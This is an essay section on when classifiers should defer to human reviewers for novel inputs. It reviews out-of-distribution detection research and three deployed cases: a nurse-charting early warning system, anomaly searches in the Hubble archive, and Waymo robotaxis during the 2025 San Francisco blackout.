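Many systems defer cases to a person when the classifier's confidence is low. In the simplest version, the developer picks a minimum confidence, such as 80%, and a person handles everything below it. A more careful version also considers whether the person is likely to do better. If m(x) is the model's probability of being right about input x, e(x) is the person's, and c is the cost of asking, measured on the same scale, the system should defer when

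e(x) − c > m(x)

Suppose a system should consult a dermatologist only if doing so raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 5 percentage points. If a classifier gives a 55% probability that a lesion is a mole, and the dermatologist is right about such lesions 62% of the time, the system should consult the dermatologist because the gain is 7 points. If the classifier's probability is 97%, it should not. A developer can train a model to make this choice using past cases that include both the correct diagnosis and the dermatologist's answer. The model can then account for the dermatologist being better at some diagnoses and the classifier at others.

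Neither version solves the problem of novel inputs. If the classifier gives a scar a 95% probability of being a basal cell carcinoma, the system won't defer to the dermatologist. Training doesn't prevent this, because the training cases include no scars on which to compare the classifier with the dermatologist. A system can add a novelty score and defer when confidence is low or novelty is high. Using both scores makes sense because, as Krumpl and colleagues found, a detector that separates novel images well may be useless for finding the classifier's errors.

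### Using people's labels to reset the threshold

A developer can't know in advance how many novel inputs a system's threshold will miss, but people's answers can show this once the system is in use. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents a system that uses those answers to keep the miss rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

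At first the system sends every input to an expert, who says whether it is novel. As labels accumulate, the system raises its threshold and lets the most familiar-looking inputs through. It still sends the expert everything it flags, plus a random 20% of what it doesn't. The random sample is essential, because without it nobody would learn about the misses. Each novel input found there counts five times in the estimate, since it stands for about four others that nobody checked. The system picks the highest threshold λ at which

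estimated miss rate(λ) + safety margin ≤ 5%

The margin shrinks as the expert finds more novel inputs. In simulations, the system had to process 1,770 inputs before it could let any through unchecked when 20% were novel, and 14,167 when 2.5% were, or about 354 novel inputs in each case. If the same number were needed in a clinic where one image in a thousand is novel, the expert would have to label about 354,000 images first.

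In these tests the system kept the miss rate at or below 5% as long as the kind of novelty stayed the same. Vishwakarma and colleagues proved a guarantee for this case, but they considered its margin too pessimistic in practice and used a narrower one in their experiments, with a nominal confidence level of 80%.

They also switched the novel images halfway through one test, from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs that looked more like the familiar images. The miss rate then exceeded the limit until the system had collected enough new labels. Using only the most recent labels made the system react faster, but with fewer labels it needed a wider margin and flagged more of the familiar images as novel. In the most cautious version, the system discards its old labels after detecting a change and sends every image to the expert again. A hospital using this version would need enough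 staff to review every image whenever that happened, without warning.

The method also depends on the expert being right. In Combalia and colleagues' study, dermatologists recognised only 26% of images of diseases missing from the training data. If experts like these supplied the labels, novel inputs they overlooked would count as familiar. The system would then control the miss rate only for the novel inputs they recognised, and its estimate of the overall miss rate would be too low.

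### Using people's labels to retrain the detector

People's labels can also change the detector itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) started with a CIFAR-10 classifier and a large pool of unlabelled images, of which 40% were familiar, 50% were noisy pictures of the known classes and 10% were novel. Their program calculates how each image would change the classifier's weights if the classifier trained on its own label for that image. It then picks the images whose effect differs most from that of the training data, measured along the direction in which the pool varies most. A person labels each of these images as one of the ten classes or none of them.

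The program uses the noisy pictures to improve the classifier and the novel ones to train a separate detector. A reviewer's label shows whether the category is new or only the conditions have changed, which a flag alone can't show.

With 1,000 labels and textures as the novel images, the detector accepted 4.9% of novel images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The strongest earlier method with the same two aims accepted 37%. That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because plain Mahalanobis distance accepted only 15% without any labels. But the classifier monitored by Mahalanobis distance classified only 75% of the noisy pictures correctly, compared with 90% after training with the labels.

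The first few hundred labels made most of the difference:

| Images labelled | Novel images accepted | Accuracy on noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 86.6% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 90.3% |
| 2,000 | 3.6% | 91.1% |

Choosing the 1,000 images at random still reduced the share of novel images accepted to 9.5%. How the images were chosen mattered more when few were labeled. Of the 100 images that differed most from the training data, 43 were novel. Only 6 were novel when Bai and colleagues instead chose 100 images close to the detector's threshold, where one might expect a person's opinion to be most useful. The resulting detector accepted 42% of novel images.

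The novel images in the pool were of the same kind as those in the test. The results therefore show how quickly a detector can learn a kind of novelty that people have already identified, but not that it would recognise a different kind. Becker and colleagues found a similar limit in people searching for rare letters.

In both studies, the labels appear to have come from the datasets rather than from people at work, so they show no effects of fatigue and include few of the mistakes that a hospital would have to expect.

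### Showing reviewers a warning

Few experiments have shown reviewers a novelty warning. The closest used the one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat, where a message about the unusual combination helped people resist the model's inflated price. But that message was always correct, whereas about 99 of every 100 warnings from the hypothetical detector above would be false if one input in a thousand were novel.

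The message also said what was unusual. Most detectors output only a score, and a reviewer who sees "unusual input" beside a photograph of a mole has to work out whether the lesion, the lighting or the ink next to it triggered the warning. A reviewer who finds nothing may reasonably conclude that the detector is wrong. The better evidence on vague warnings comes from vision-language models. When told that something was wrong with a picture, they found more real faults but also invented faults in most normal photographs. Whether people would do the same is unknown.

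Showing reviewers a detector's warnings also makes their judgements less independent of the detector's. A reviewer who usually agrees with the detector will miss the same novel inputs it does, because the absence of a warning suggests that nothing is wrong. Having reviewers record a first impression before they see any warning could help, but only where a person looks at every case anyway.

### The record of human and AI teams

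Research on human and AI teams in general gives mixed grounds for optimism. In *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combined people's labels for noisy photographs with those of image classifiers, using a formula that included both sides' confidence. Combining a person with a classifier could give better results than combining two people or two classifiers. This could happen even when one side was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy was small enough given the correlation between their confidence. The lesson is the same as in the table of overlaps, but applied to familiar categories under changed conditions.

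That study merged the answers with a formula, but in most workplaces a person sees the machine's answer and decides what to do with it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people and AI systems working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better or when the task was to make a decision.

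Novel inputs could be an exception to this discouraging average, because people may well do better than the classifier on them, as the dermatologists did on skin diseases absent from the training data. But reviewers have that advantage only on novel cases, and they have to know which cases those are. On other cases, they may change correct answers to wrong ones.

Laboratory results leave out much of what determines whether combining detectors and people works, such as who is available to answer and what happens until they do. Three systems already in use divide the work between detectors and people in different ways.

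### Nurses' charting as a warning sign

The CONCERN Early Warning System, developed at Columbia University and partner hospitals, treats nurses as the detector. Nurses may notice that a patient looks paler or recovers more slowly after being turned over, before any standard measurement changes. They respond by checking the patient more often and writing more in the record. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at the extra entries, and electronic records lack anything as visible as a coloured sheet of paper at the front of a chart.

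The software uses such changes in charting to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which all the nurses and doctors on the team can see. A double click shows what contributed to the score. The developers trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays.

The model learned from many earlier cases of deterioration, so it is not an out-of-distribution detector. It is included here because it uses a person's sense that something is unusual without asking the person to report it. As discussed earlier, the evidence that such worry is accurate is uneven, and many hunches are never recorded.

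*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, reports a trial covering 60,893 hospital stays. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or continue with usual care. In the units with the icon, 181 patients died, compared with 265 in the others. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in the units with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

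NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% in the units with the icon and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Average stays were about 15 hours shorter with the icon, a reduction of 9%, not the 11% stated in the trial report. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% higher, with 505 in the units with the icon and 377 in the others. Rossetti and colleagues interpret these transfers as earlier treatment rather than false alarms, but some may have been unnecessary, and we can't tell how many from the number of transfers alone.

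A later analysis by members of the team, listed on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page, gives their interpretation some support. Among 54 patients who developed sepsis and whose score had changed before an unplanned transfer, those who moved to intensive care sooner after the change were less likely to die, and all those who moved more than 36 hours after it died. But the sample was small, and doctors may have had other reasons for moving some patients late.

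Because the trial compared the icon with usual care, not with an icon based on vital signs, it shows that the whole arrangement helped but not how much of the benefit came from the nurses' charting. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of hospital warning systems, says their benefit may depend on the whole chain from measurement to treatment, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

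In this system a nurse first notices a problem, the software passes the concern on, and the care team decides what to do. The hospitals didn't change their rules about when to call for help. The software can't flag a problem that no nurse has reacted to, and it shows no score during a patient's first 24 hours in hospital. It also depends on nurses' habits, because a worried nurse who has no time to write leaves the same record as one who isn't worried.

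That could be a problem on an overwhelmed ward. The icons don't interrupt anyone, so a surge of red ones would not stop other work if many patients deteriorated at once. But nurses might then chart less about each patient, and the scores could fall just as the danger rises. The trial ran from 2020 to 2022, when hospitals were short of staff, and the icon still helped over the year as a whole, though a yearly average can't show whether it helped on the worst nights.

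### Odd objects in the Hubble archive

Astronomers have far more images than anyone could look at. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) describes a search with a program called AnomalyMatch. A person viewing one image a second for eight hours a day would need more than nine years to see them all. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate wouldn't help much, since it would wrongly flag about five million images.

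AnomalyMatch ranks the images, and a person looks at the top of the list. The search began with three labelled objects of interest and many ordinary and unlabelled images. The user marked which of the highest-ranked images were unusual, and the program added these to its training examples, retrained, and ranked the images again. The user then repeated the process.

The search turned up 810 objects that did not appear in the scientific literature, about 65% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 1,250. Most of the 810 were probably rare rather than novel in the sense used here, since a particular object can be missing from the literature even if astronomers know hundreds like it. The stronger candidates for real novelty are the high-scoring objects that the astronomers could not classify. The paper shows ten examples of these.

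A person is necessary here because not everything unusual is interesting. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that programs also flag faults in the images as anomalies. The paper concerns Astronomaly, an earlier tool that Lochner and Bassett introduced in 2021. Users score how interesting each object is, and the tool moves the dull ones down the list. Astronomaly has led to the discovery of a new type of radio source, a steep and uneven ring named SAURON, whose physics astronomers still don't understand.

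With both tools, the software ranks the objects and the astronomer judges those near the top. Nobody sees the objects near the bottom, and the number of discoveries doesn't show how many others the program missed. Training on the user's answers could make the program miss more objects of some kinds. If a user rates colliding galaxies highly, the program will show more of them and may rank other kinds of strange object lower. Checking a random sample from further down the list, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do, would reveal common misses but hardly any rare ones. If one image in 100,000 was of interest, a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none.

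A surge of flags causes little trouble for an astronomer searching an archive. Unlike most reviewers of automated decisions, the astronomer can stop at any point on the list and return to it next year, because the objects will still be in the archive.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The taxis sometimes also sent requests to remote employees to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests created a backlog.

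According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these cars were stuck in traffic rather than stopped at dark traffic lights. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone had to fetch it after the rest.

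A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. If employees can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last will wait six minutes for an answer. Each waiting car can also block others.

Staffing calculations usually assume that cars need help at different times, for unrelated reasons. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That may be ample on an ordinary day, but in a blackout hundreds of cars request help at once for the same reason.

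City staff bore part of the burden. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first asked the companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's emergency line, one of which lasted 53 minutes. Most of the reported incidents came after 6 pm, when the service had already stopped taking passengers.

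The cars had recognised the situation correctly. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and even an excellent detector might have found nothing novel about any one of them. The novelty was in how many there were. A detector that scores inputs one at a time can't detect this, but a simple count of requests can. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send them less often.

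In this system, the car detects a novel situation, an employee confirms, and the car drives. If nobody answers, the car stays where it is. That default is sensible for one car at a quiet crossing, but much less so for several cars on a street that an ambulance needs. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

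Remote staff never see the cases in which a car is confident and wrong, because the car sends no request for help. Outsiders can't easily judge how common these cases are, or how much the cars depend on people. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff step in. San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo also declined, at a city hearing in March 2026, to say how many remote operators it has per car in operation, or when it would have more capacity.

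Waymo has in effect raised the threshold for flagging a crossing during blackouts by having its cars send fewer confirmation requests. This shortens the queue, but people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo could recover some of the lost information by having staff review a random sample of the unconfirmed crossings afterwards, when the review would not delay any cars.
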